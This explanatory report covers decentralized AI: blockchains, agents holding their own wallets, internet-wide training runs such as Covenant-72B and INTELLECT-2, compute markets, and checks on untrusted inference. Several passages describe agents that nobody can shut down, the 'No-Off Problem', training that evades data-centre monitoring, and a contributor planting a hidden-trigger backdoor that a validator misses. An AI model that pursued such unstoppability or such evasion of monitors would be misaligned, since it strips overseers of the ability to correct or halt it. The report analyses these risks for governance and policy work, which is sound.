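# Decentralized AI on blockchains and peer-to-peer networks: how it works, what it offers, what it risks and why it is hard to govern

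## What decentralized AI is and the parts it is built from

Decentralized AI is artificial intelligence whose training, computing power, funding or control is shared among many independent parties. Most such systems use a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep together, to coordinate people who have no particular reason to trust one another. The field includes language models that strangers train jointly over the internet, markets in which people rent out graphics processors, and software agents that spend money from their own accounts. More often, a single company controls an AI system. OpenAI, for example, trains the model behind ChatGPT, runs it on servers it controls, and can change or withdraw the service when it likes.

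### The building blocks

A peer-to-peer network is a set of computers that exchange data directly, without a central server. In BitTorrent, a familiar file-sharing system, someone downloading a film fetches pieces of it from users who already have them and passes pieces on to others. If one user disconnects, the others keep sharing the file.

A blockchain adds a common record to such a network. Suppose Alice pays Bob in ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency. Her computer announces the payment to the network. Validators, the computers that maintain the record, check that she has the money, agree on the payment's place in the order of transactions, and add it to their own copies as part of a batch, or block. Each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who altered an old payment would break every later link. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from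 the US standards agency NIST, therefore describes blockchains as ledgers that are "tamper evident and tamper resistant" and usually have no central authority.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, compare a blockchain to a public bulletin board to which people can only add. Every reader sees the same board, so no one can spend the same money twice, and a valid message is eventually posted even if some validators want to keep it off. Because every validator repeats every computation, running a large language model on a blockchain is impractical. Instead, the model runs on ordinary machines elsewhere, and the blockchain handles the payments, votes and records.

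A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain that people use for payment, rewards or votes. For example, people can spend RENDER on time on the Render network's graphics processors, though many buy it only because they hope its price will rise. Stake means tokens that their owner locks up to gain influence or rewards. Ethereum's validators stake ether and lose some of it if they cheat.

Alice shows that she ordered the payment by signing it with her private key, a secret number that authorizes spending from her address. Ethereum's documentation, in *Ethereum accounts*, gives the example of a thief, Eve, who broadcasts an order to move five of Alice's ether to herself. The order fails because it lacks a signature that only Alice's key can produce and that anyone can check. A wallet is the software that keeps the key, while the money stays on the ledger. Creating a key is free and needs nobody's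 approval, so the system is permissionless, meaning that no owner or authority decides who can join. It also means that a program can hold a key as easily as a person can.

A smart contract is a program that sits on a blockchain and runs as written when someone calls it. The documentation page *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine and gives the example of a child's fund that allows withdrawals only after a certain date.

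The code of a smart contract is permanent once it is on the chain, but developers can still make its rules replaceable. As *Upgrading smart contracts* explains, they can divide a program in two. Users deal with the first contract, called the proxy, which stores the balances and the address of a second contract that contains the rules. Nobody can edit the code of either contract, but whoever controls the proxy can point it at a different second contract, and the child's fund might then pay out to the parent. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024), a study of 44 million contracts, put the share of such upgradeable proxies at 3%. This figure counts contracts rather than the money in them, so it gives little assurance about any particular one.

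A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that manages funds or software through token votes and smart contracts. CityDAO, for example, bought 40 acres near Yellowstone National Park. In the textbook version, the treasury sits in a smart contract that pays out automatically when a vote passes. But according to *What is a DAO?*, the founders of Nouns DAO can veto a successful vote, and a DAO with thousands of voters may keep its money in a wallet shared by five to twenty trusted members.

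The remaining two parts come from AI. One is the open-weight model. Anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run or alter the model. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are examples. Someone who downloads Gemma can train it further on legal documents, or train it to stop refusing requests, and Google cannot take the copy back.

An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions. While a chatbot can recommend a flight, an agent with a browser and a wallet can also buy the ticket. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is everything around the model, including its standing instructions, memory, tools and limits. Two agents with the same model can behave quite differently if their harnesses differ.

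### Six layers, each a matter of degree

In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) found no definition of "decentralized" that works across computing. Their running example is federated learning, in which many devices train a model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a central server, which combines them. Machine-learning researchers often call this decentralized because the data stays with its owners. But it is centralized under the engineer Paul Baran's classic scheme, which sorts networks by the shape of their connections, because everything passes through one server.

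Allen and colleagues informally consider a system decentralized if no single entity or small cluster can exert meaningful control over it. They add that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". The test works only if one also specifies which part of the system it applies to. Hu and Rong divide an AI system into six layers and assess how decentralized it is at each one.

| Layer | What it settles | A centralized case | A decentralized case |
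|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Who controls the parameters | Google's Gemini, which users reach only through Google | Altered copies of Llama or Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models |
| Training | Who trains and adjusts the model | Google's or Meta's own data centers | Prime Intellect's runs across many owners' machines |
| Compute | Where the model runs | Amazon's cloud service, AWS | Akash, where anyone can offer or hire processors |
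| Harness | Who sets the agent's behavior | ChatGPT, whose provider sets the limits and tools | ElizaOS, a free framework that anyone can copy and change |
| Identity and assets | Who the agent is, and who pays | A company account with named staff and a corporate budget | An agent with no traceable person behind it, paying from its own wallet |
| Ownership | Who can overrule the system | One company | A DAO or, at the extreme, nobody |

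Akash is a compute network, a market where strangers rent out processors in exchange for tokens. The industry calls such markets decentralized physical infrastructure networks, or DePIN.

Each row has options between its two ends. Access to weights ranges from Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which only selected partners could use in May 2026, to models that anyone can query for a fee, then downloadable models, and finally altered copies that no single party can recall. On the compute layer, the options between AWS and Akash include a company's own server room and a computer at home.

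A company's chatbot is centralized on all six layers. If something goes wrong, the company can quickly rewrite the chatbot's instructions or take it offline, and a court knows whom to contact.

Running a downloaded model on a home computer is partly centralized and partly decentralized. Hu and Rong's example is a Mac Mini running a compressed model with 27 billion parameters. A company trained the model in its own data center, but it can't control a copy that is already on someone's computer, and people who monitor data centers can't see that copy run. Within each household, control is centralized, since one person chooses the harness, pays for the electricity and can turn the computer off. Control becomes more decentralized as more households run their own copies.

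Hu and Rong give Spore.fun as an example of agents that have their own wallets and run on rented machines. In this experiment, agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing, and create altered copies of themselves when the market value of their token passes a threshold. They run on Phala, a compute network, inside trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor designed so that the machine's owner can't read them). Hu and Rong write that even the people who launched these agents cannot inspect them, take their funds or shut them down. If so, the agents are close to self-sovereign, meaning they can fund and keep running themselves without anyone's help or permission. But they still need machines to rent, and their tokens have value only while people want to buy them. The account of Spore.fun also leaves out the training layer, and an agent that uses Llama relies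 on a model that Meta trained.

Hu and Rong argue that partial decentralization adds up across layers until no single point of intervention can govern the whole. This seems right where the centralized part is already complete, as training is for a downloaded model. It is less convincing where the system needs the centralized part every day. Such a part is a chokepoint, a party or service on which the system still depends and through which others can limit it. Wu (2026) gives an example in *Where AI meets blockchain*, an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. When AWS failed in October 2025, the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood went down within minutes. Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running, but customers who could reach them only through Coinbase were cut off.

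Hu and Rong worry about what they call a governance vacuum, in which a system matters enough to need rules but lacks what existing rules assume. This can be an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a person or organization to answer for the system, or an incapacitation gap, where someone is answerable but acting against them does not stop or change the system.

### From file sharing to agents with wallets

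Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterweights and Complementarities*, trace the idea to the distributed computing of the 1950s, but its popular history starts with file sharing. Napster (1999) let users copy music from each other's computers while the company kept the central index. The service closed in 2001 after American courts ruled against the company. BitTorrent, released that same year, did not depend on a company-run index that could be shut down.

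Bitcoin followed in 2009 and applied the peer-to-peer approach to money, with a ledger that no bank maintains. Ethereum, launched in 2015, made the ledger programmable and became the first widely used platform for smart contracts, which the computer scientist Nick Szabo had described in 1994. On the AI side, Google introduced federated learning in 2017. Large language models then pushed AI toward centralization, since training a leading model could cost more than $100 million. Li and colleagues consider this the main reason to want a decentralized alternative.

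The two lines met in 2024, when developers began to give language-model agents wallets. The project ai16z presented itself as a venture fund organized as a DAO and led by an agent, and Spore.fun's agents use ElizaOS, the framework that came out of ai16z. In May 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets a website quote a price to a program, which pays in stablecoins (tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) and then repeats its request. ERC-8004, a shared registry of agent identities, opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. Early in 2026 more than 70 independent operators together trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters.

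### How large the sector is

The most quoted figure is the market value of the tokens. In the updated version of their 2025 survey, *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues counted 979 tokens from projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, worth a total of $16.03 billion on September 1, 2026. Wu estimated in May that AI and compute tokens made up roughly 1–2% of the cryptocurrency market.

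Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in circulation. It does not measure revenue or money invested in the projects, and it reflects buyers' hopes as much as what the systems do. Ten projects account for 57.8% of the total, while the median token has a market value of about $234,000. Some of the large projects, such as Internet Computer, are general-purpose blockchains with many other uses, so part of the $16 billion has little to do with AI. The count also leaves out projects without a token. Shen and colleagues found 441 of these in public code repositories, 266 of them under active development. The growing number of tokens does not mean that the sector is gaining value. The combined value of the 275 tokens that had a price in April 2025 fell from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion over the next seventeen months.

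Usage is much harder to find. Shen and colleagues examined x402 payments on Base, a low-fee network that runs on top of Ethereum, from the first activity in November 2025 to September 1, 2026. They found 432,913 payments worth a total of $130,171, with a median of about a tenth of a cent. Some $103,687 of the total moved on a single day in December, much of it the same money passing from one address to the next. The number of payments peaked at 240,098 in March 2026 and had dropped to 1,098 by August. These figures are a lower bound, because they cover one version of the protocol on one network and miss payments that take other routes. However, the missing payments would have to be enormous to bring usage close to the level that token prices suggest.

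## Training a model on computers scattered across the internet

Of the six layers, training is the hardest to spread over many owners, because the computers doing it must exchange huge amounts of data. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the computer calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that describe how a small change to each parameter would have improved the predictions, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Training a large model takes far more arithmetic than one machine can do, so developers copy the model onto many machines, give each one different text, and average the gradients after every step to keep the copies identical.

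### Why training normally takes place in one building

Data centers make this exchange practical with very fast cables. According to *Agora* (2026), by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research, processors inside one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and neighboring machines exchange tens of gigabytes. Ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousandth of what neighboring machines exchange.

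If each number in the gradient takes up 2 bytes, the gradient of a model with 72 billion parameters is 144 gigabytes, or 1,152 billion bits. A connection that uploads 100 million bits a second (100 Mb/s) needs 11,520 seconds, or 3.2 hours, to send it once. The company Covenant AI and its partners trained a model of this size over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant was allowed 20 minutes of computing for every 30 steps, or 40 seconds a step. If participants had uploaded the full gradient at 100 Mb/s after each step, their machines would have been idle more than 99% of the time. With 17 participants the run needed about 165,000 steps, so the uploads alone would have taken about 60 years.

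Breakdowns are the other difficulty. In ordinary training, no step can finish until every machine has finished its part. Avraham and colleagues point out that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, even though Meta controlled all 16,384 processors. Computers run by strangers drop out far more often.

### Train alone, then average

The usual remedy is to exchange data less often and to send less each time. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the basic method, DiLoCo, in 2023. One round goes like this:

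1. All R participants start with the same shared model, θ.
2. Participant r trains a private copy on separate text for H steps and ends up with θᵣ.
3. Participant r uploads only the difference, dᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
4. Everyone averages the differences and updates the shared model: θ(new) = θ − α × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_R) / R, where α sets the size of the update and is often 1.

Suppose one parameter in the shared model is 0.80. Alice's training lowers her copy to 0.74, and Bob's lowers his to 0.78. They upload the decreases, 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04, so the shared value becomes 0.76.

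The difference has as many numbers as a gradient, so an upload still takes 3.2 hours. It just happens once every H steps. To shorten the upload itself, participants compress it. SparseLoCo, the version of DiLoCo behind Covenant-72B, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest differences in each block. It rounds each of them to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to mark its position. That makes 896 bits per block, where full 32-bit numbers would need 131,072, so the upload shrinks 146-fold. (Compared with the 2-byte numbers in the example, it shrinks 73-fold.)

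Throwing away 98% of the differences would lose a lot of learning, so participants save the remainder, eᵣ, and add it to the next round. If C stands for the compression and sᵣ for what participant r actually sends:

- sᵣ = C(dᵣ + β × eᵣ)
- eᵣ(new) = dᵣ + β × eᵣ − sᵣ

The factor β, which was 0.95 for Covenant-72B, makes old leftovers fade gradually. The sᵣ then replace the dᵣ in the average.

For the 72-billion-parameter example, with H = 30 and a round 100-fold compression, the effect is as follows.

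| What participants upload | Upload time at 100 Mb/s | Computing time between uploads | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, every step | 3.2 hours | 40 seconds | 0.3% |
| Compressed gradient, every step | 115 seconds | 40 seconds | 26% |
| Full difference, every 30 steps | 3.2 hours | 20 minutes | 9% |
| Compressed difference, every 30 steps | 115 seconds | 20 minutes | 91% |

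Neither measure is enough alone. The table also leaves out download time. With 20 participants, each one must download 27 gigabytes of the others' updates per round, which takes about seven minutes at 500 Mb/s.

When participants train separate copies of a model, the copies drift apart between rounds of averaging, which lowers the quality of the result. In the DiLoCo experiments, up to 500 local steps between rounds lowered quality only slightly. The number of participants may matter more. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, cites evidence that going from one participant to eight hurts training as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 participants gives a factor of six, though nobody has tried training at that size.

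DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the entire model, which rules out home computers if the model is large. Pluralis instead splits the model by layers. In its Agora system, each participant holds one slice. A coordinating program called a trainer carries the intermediate results for each piece of text from slice to slice, then back to compute the gradients. Pluralis compresses these results about a hundredfold. Splitting is easier with bigger models because doubling a model's width doubles the data that crosses between slices but quadruples the arithmetic inside them.

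### Checking work from strangers

If anyone may join and earn tokens, some people will send junk, copy a neighbor's work or try to sabotage the model. Redoing each calculation to check it would take as much computing as the training, and the answers still would not match exactly because processors round numbers slightly differently.

Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, in which a validator (here, a program that grades contributions) tests whether an update helps by measuring the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying it. Each participant is also assigned a portion of the text. If Eve copies Bob's update, it will tend to improve the model more on Bob's text than on hers, and Gauntlet then gives her a negative score. The validator keeps a running ranking, selects at most 20 updates per round, and scales them so that one enormous update can't outweigh the others.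 On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in a round and the validator used 16.9 of the submissions.

This catches useless work well. It is much weaker against a participant who trains on the assigned text as required but also teaches the model to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase, because that would barely change the average error.

Reinforcement learning allows a stricter check. The model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Strangers can generate the attempts without changing the model's parameters. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), each worker submitted a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with its answers. A trusted validator can recompute the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the worker generated the text, and the fingerprint won't match if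 the worker used a smaller or altered model. The validator also checks that workers attempted the problems they were assigned, so they can't pick easy ones. Workers who fail these checks lose their place and forfeit stake.

### The main runs

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, ran its experiments over two weeks in 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained, and trained it further on 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks. Epoch AI counts more than 800 participating machines, which did about 4.5 times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. Each new version of the model was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes to reach the participating machines, so they used versions two or more steps old. This seems to do little harm. In a trial on a smaller model, answers from versions up to four steps old worked as well as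 answers from the current version.

INTELLECT-2 did slightly better than QwQ-32B, a model trained in a company's data center, on tests of mathematics and programming. It scored 78.8% against 76.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, and 67.8% against 66.1% on the programming test. It did slightly worse at following instructions.

Prime Intellect also kept the crucial steps for itself. It made every change to the parameters on its own trusted cluster, and it ran the validators, the servers that distributed the model and the program that assigned the work. Only the generation of answers was open to everyone, although Hu and Rong cite INTELLECT-2 as an example of training becoming fully decentralized.

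Covenant-72B went further, because outsiders computed the updates. At least 70 participants helped at some point to pre-train it from scratch on 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly web text. Each needed a server with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so "permissionless" here means open to anyone with that sort of equipment. They probably also had unusually fast connections. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took only 70 seconds per round at no more than 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down. But by their own compression settings, an update is about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload at that speed, and downloading the other participants' updates would take around ten minutes. Either the connections were faster than reported, or the paper's megabits are meant to be megabytes.

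Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%, and INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-trained model from Prime Intellect, scored 32.7%. Covenant-72B was behind Llama 2 on several other tests, including one of everyday common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). So internet training with open participation can produce a model comparable to one from an ordinary data-center run of similar size, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and current leading models are far ahead of it.

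The centralized parts of the run were the validator, the data that Covenant AI had prepared in advance, and Cloudflare's storage service, through which all the updates passed. Covenant AI also adjusted the run along the way, extending the schedule when fewer people took part than expected and reducing α from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled. The final stage, which turned the model into a chatbot, took place outside the network.

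Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest run of its kind. It ran on Subnet 3 of the Bittensor blockchain, which other developers took over under the name Teutonic after Covenant AI left in a quarrel. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), they planned a model 14 times larger within about four weeks. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reports that the new project's leader, known online as Const, said they would train a model with one trillion parameters.

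In August 2026 they finished a model with 8.6 billion parameters, less than 1% of that size. *Teutonic-I 10B*, by dendriteholdings, describes the method, which uses a contest instead of averaging. Anyone can download the current best model, train it in any way they like and submit the result, which replaces the old one if it predicts text measurably better. Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded. The resulting model averaged 62.3% across 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. That would be remarkable for a model an eighth of the size, but the developers have not named the 12 datasets or documented any check for test questions in the training data. According to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, the 110 billion parameters of a larger successor still have random values, so it is untrained.

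Pluralis opened its own run to much less powerful hardware. Over 40 days in 2026, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, helped train Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. Outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a data center would have. This is one of the few direct efficiency comparisons available, but it doesn't account for cost. Allen and colleagues complain that the industry has concentrated on showing that decentralized training is possible and neglected to compare its cost with that of centralized training.

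### How the runs compare with legal thresholds

Two laws use training compute to decide which models get extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Pre-training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, because predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter and computing the gradient takes about four more. For Covenant-72B, that is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

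| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Times below 10²⁵ (EU) | Times below 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 170 | 1,700 |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 35 | 350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 21 | 210 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 390 | 3,900 |

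Prime Intellect gives no token total for INTELLECT-2, but an upper limit on its computation can be estimated. Each step used 4,096 answers and took about 22 minutes, so two weeks allows about 900 steps. If every answer had reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, the updates would have taken about 2 × 10²² operations, or about 10²³ including the workers' share. Most answers were much shorter, so the actual total was lower. These figures exclude the computation Alibaba had already used to train QwQ-32B. Teutonic-I's computation can't be bounded in a comparable way because its contestants trained privately and did not have to report how much they used.

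In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. This implies roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4. Epoch AI also found that the compute used in leading companies' training runs was growing about fivefold a year. If that pace has held, their largest runs in late 2026 use a few times 10²⁷ operations, several thousand times as many as Covenant-72B.

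### How far such training can grow

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth won't stop decentralized training from growing. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple methods to reduce communication, training locally for 100 steps between exchanges and sending updates as 8-bit numbers. Adding newer compression methods would in theory allow a run with about 64 times as much compute.

Participants are harder to find. To judge how many a network might attract, Epoch AI looked at earlier projects that pooled strangers' computers. Folding@home, a volunteer effort to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak in 2020. At that rate, the network would perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is above the EU threshold and about the scale of GPT-4's training run. Bitcoin's miners, who earn money for taking part, own about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum spent on AI hardware would support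 a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

The Bitcoin comparison makes decentralized training look more promising than it is. Mining machines can't train a model, so the $30 billion only shows what people might spend. Miners also work independently, each guessing at numbers, so the ten-thousandth miner is as useful as the first, while the ten-thousandth participant in DiLoCo is probably less useful than the first.

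Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. It calculated that, at current growth rates, these runs would take five and a half years to catch up with the frontier, and judged this unlikely to happen before 2030. Growth since then looks slower. Twenty-fold growth from the largest run in the survey, about 6 × 10²³, would have produced a run near 10²⁵ by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B falls within the survey's existing range, and Pluralis-8B is smaller. One year of results from so few runs is limited evidence, but it doesn't support a forecast of rapid catch-up.

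### The No-Off Problem

If an ordinary training run turns dangerous, a few people at one company can shut it down. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that nobody could do this to a model on a large decentralized network. Long, who works at Pluralis, describes a design in which contributors earn a share in the model, the network stores it in pieces, and no one can ever extract a complete copy. The model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all the pieces, so stopping it would require nearly everyone to leave at about the same time.

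Training runs are harder to stop when a capable model earns income for its contributors. Those who quit lose that income, and new people can take their places. Outsiders might wreck a run by joining in large numbers and sending bad updates, forfeiting their stake each time, but this works only if the network checks updates occasionally. If better protection against cheating lets the network check every update with little computation, Long thinks the only remaining way to stop a run may be physical, such as cutting the communication lines.

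The recent runs look different from this. Prime Intellect could have ended INTELLECT-2 by switching off its training cluster. Covenant-72B would have stalled if the validator had stopped selecting updates or if Cloudflare had closed the storage accounts. Every participant had a full copy of the model and could have carried on alone or regrouped, but with far less computing power and without the people who were adjusting the settings. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, its successors replaced the training system and started again with a tiny model instead of continuing the 72-billion-parameter one.

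Pluralis-8B is the most telling case because Long is one of its developers. Pluralis's machines held the first and last slices of the model, computed all the averages and decided who could join. Contributors held only middle slices, which are useless on their own. Avraham and colleagues say the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", though they hope to remove that dependence.

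The No-Off Problem thus warns about a system that nobody has built. But Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and the Teutonic team have all already released their parameters for anyone to download, and that can't be undone.

Long nevertheless expects decentralized training to reduce the overall danger. He reasons that pooled training would ease the race between companies, that the public could see what went into a model, and that no one could strip its safeguards in private if no one had a full copy. The last point doesn't apply to models whose parameters anyone can download. How much the public can see depends on the project. Lidin and colleagues name the web text they used, but Teutonic-I was trained on undisclosed datasets and has no documented safety training.

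### Policies that watch large data centers

Many proposals for overseeing AI depend on the need for an enormous data center to train a powerful model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes these sites as attractive targets for oversight because they are easy to detect and few organizations own them. It distinguishes two ways this could change: large companies could split a training run among their own sites, or communities could train models over the internet.

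The first seems much closer to the scale that regulators care about. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Companies have a practical reason to try this because it is hard to supply five gigawatts in one place, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out. But each site would be huge, and a single company would own it and answer for it. An inspector would have to count the sites together, which is more a problem of reporting rules than of detection.

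Community runs are harder to spot from outside. A Covenant-72B participant needed a server that fits in one cabinet, so satellite images and electricity records would show nothing unusual. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in the same time would have taken about 360 such servers running at once, or somewhat more to make up for the losses from averaging, and none of them would look like a frontier data center.

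Yet an open run can hardly be secret, because it has to advertise for participants. Covenant-72B left a public record of its participants on the blockchain, which Lidin and colleagues used to count them. A regulator could have watched the whole run. Its difficulty would have been deciding whom to order to stop, though for the runs so far that is fairly clearly the company operating the validator or the training cluster.

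A private group with the same software is more worrying. Twenty organizations that trust each other and want to hide a training run could spread it over twenty modest sites without a token, an advertisement or a public ledger. The methods that let strangers train a model together would work even better for them, and they would not need Gauntlet.

Monitors who can't detect someone running a downloaded model can't detect that person retraining it either, and Hu and Rong note that a single graphics card is enough for retraining. Most of the computing behind INTELLECT-2 probably went into training its base model, QwQ-32B, at Alibaba. A monitor could have seen that work, but not the later changes made on other people's machines.

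## Renting computing power and running models without a central provider

Strangers' machines can run a trained model much more easily than they can train one. Running a model to get answers, called inference, involves no gradients and needs few processors. According to Allen and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors can serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. A single owner can therefore do a whole job, so the slow connections between participants that hamper training matter much less. The buyer still has to find that owner and decide whether to trust the answers.

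### One job on Akash

Suppose Alice wants to run Qwen on a rented server to summarize 10,000 contracts. She doesn't need the answers at once, which makes this the kind of job that Allen and colleagues think suits compute networks best. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* explains how the network would handle it:

1. Bob, who owns a suitable server, installs Akash's provider software and registers the hardware on the blockchain.
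2. Alice writes a file that lists the software she wants to run, the processors she needs and the most she will pay. She posts her request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about $5.
3. The request stays open for about five minutes. Bob and other owners bid at or below Alice's limit, usually within two minutes.
4. Alice picks Bob's bid, and the blockchain records a lease at that price.
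5. Alice sends the detailed instructions straight to Bob's server, which downloads the software and starts it, typically in under a minute.
6. With each new block, about every six seconds, the blockchain pays Bob out of Alice's deposit. A bid of one cent a block comes to $6 an hour. When Alice closes the lease, she gets the rest of the deposit back.

The blockchain records the request, the bids, the lease and the payments, but not the model, the contracts or the summaries. Payment depends only on time, so Bob earns his $6 an hour even if the summaries are bad, until Alice notices and ends the lease.

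Companies handle some of the rest. Alice can pay by credit card through Akash's website, or skip the site and send her request with command-line software. Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing* names Overclock Labs as the company that maintains the code, while token holders vote on upgrades and settings. To guard against false hardware claims, buyers can accept bids only from owners whose equipment an auditor has inspected. Akash Network's *Architectural Overview* describes these auditors as independent. They sign their findings on the blockchain, but buyers still have to trust them.

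The company has a larger role at io.net, another compute network. Owners must open an account with it, using a login from Google, Apple, X or Worldcoin, and new devices must wait 12 hours before they can take jobs, according to its *device onboarding* page. Every hour, io.net tests whether devices have the computing power their owners claim. *Proof of Work*, another page of its documentation, says this can occupy a device for up to 15 minutes. A separate test checks that a rented processor is working only for the customer who rented it. io.net's early documentation, *Business technical*, says this is enough because customers pay by the hour. The separate test stops an owner from renting one card to two people, but it doesn't show that any result is correct.

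Small owners can also take part, within limits. In February Akash (2026) opened a trial for people with gaming computers, who start their machine from a USB drive containing Akash's own operating system. The first phase accepted only two of Nvidia's fastest consumer cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090. Hu and Rong include phones among the devices that can run a model outside a data center, but phones can realistically run only small models. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, far more memory than a phone has. Splitting the model among many phones would bring back the slow exchange of data between machines.

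### How a buyer can check a stranger's work

Alice rented a whole machine and chose the software herself. Many customers buy answers instead, for example from Chutes, a service on the Bittensor blockchain whose hosts run open-weight models for a fee. The host then controls the software and can save money by cheating. It could advertise a 70-billion-parameter model and run an 8-billion-parameter one, a swap that *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses to test its detection method. It could also quantize the model, storing each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to a quarter but can make the answers worse. *NanoZK* (2026) also mentions canned responses. The customer still receives fluent text in all these cases.

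Researchers have proposed five main kinds of check.

| Check | Extra cost | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the job | As much computing as the job itself, or less if the checker repeats only a sample | Detects even a compressed copy of the right model | Someone must run a trusted copy |
| Accepting results unless challenged | Record-keeping by the host, and rechecking by others | One honest challenger can expose a false result | Customers wait, and challengers need to see the input |
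| Cryptographic proof | Far more computing than the job itself | Requires no trust in the host or its hardware | Too slow for most uses of large models |
| Statistical checks on outputs | A few hundred tokens per test | Needs no cooperation from the host | The host may recognize the test |
| TEE | Small | Also hides the customer's data from the host | Relies on the chip's maker and on the chip resisting its owner |

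The rounding differences that complicate checks on training also make it harder to check a host's answer by repeating the job. *DiFR* (2025) gets around this by feeding the answer through a trusted copy of the model and measuring how closely each token matches what that copy would have produced. After 300 tokens, a randomly chosen answer from a 4-bit copy looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the full model more than 999 times in 1,000. *VeriLLM* (2025) gives the checking to other members of the network, who each recompute part of the work.

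The checker needs to repeat only some requests. If a host cheats on a fraction f of its requests and the checker repeats n of them at random, the chance of missing every false answer is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 50 checks, a host that cheats on a tenth of its requests has about a 0.5% chance of going undetected. A host that cheats on one request in a hundred has a 61% chance, but it saves very little money by cheating so rarely.

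Under the challenge method, the host locks up collateral and posts its result, which anyone can dispute for a limited time. In a dispute, a smart contract requires the host and the challenger to each submit a fingerprint of their computer's memory at the halfway point of the job. If the fingerprints match, the error lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. The process repeats on the half containing the error until only one step remains, which takes about 30 rounds for a job of a billion steps. The contract then performs that step itself to settle the dispute and takes the loser's collateral.

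Some blockchains already settle disputes about simple transactions this way. AI is harder because both sides' numbers must match, so designers either make every machine do the arithmetic in the same order or accept differences up to a measured limit. Alice would also object because anyone who might challenge Bob would need to read her contracts.

A host can use cryptographic proofs to show which model produced an answer. It first publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, then attaches to each answer a proof that those parameters produced it. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but Allen and colleagues report that producing it takes orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer. Most systems also convert the model to simpler numbers to make the proof manageable, so the proven answer may differ from the ordinary model's.

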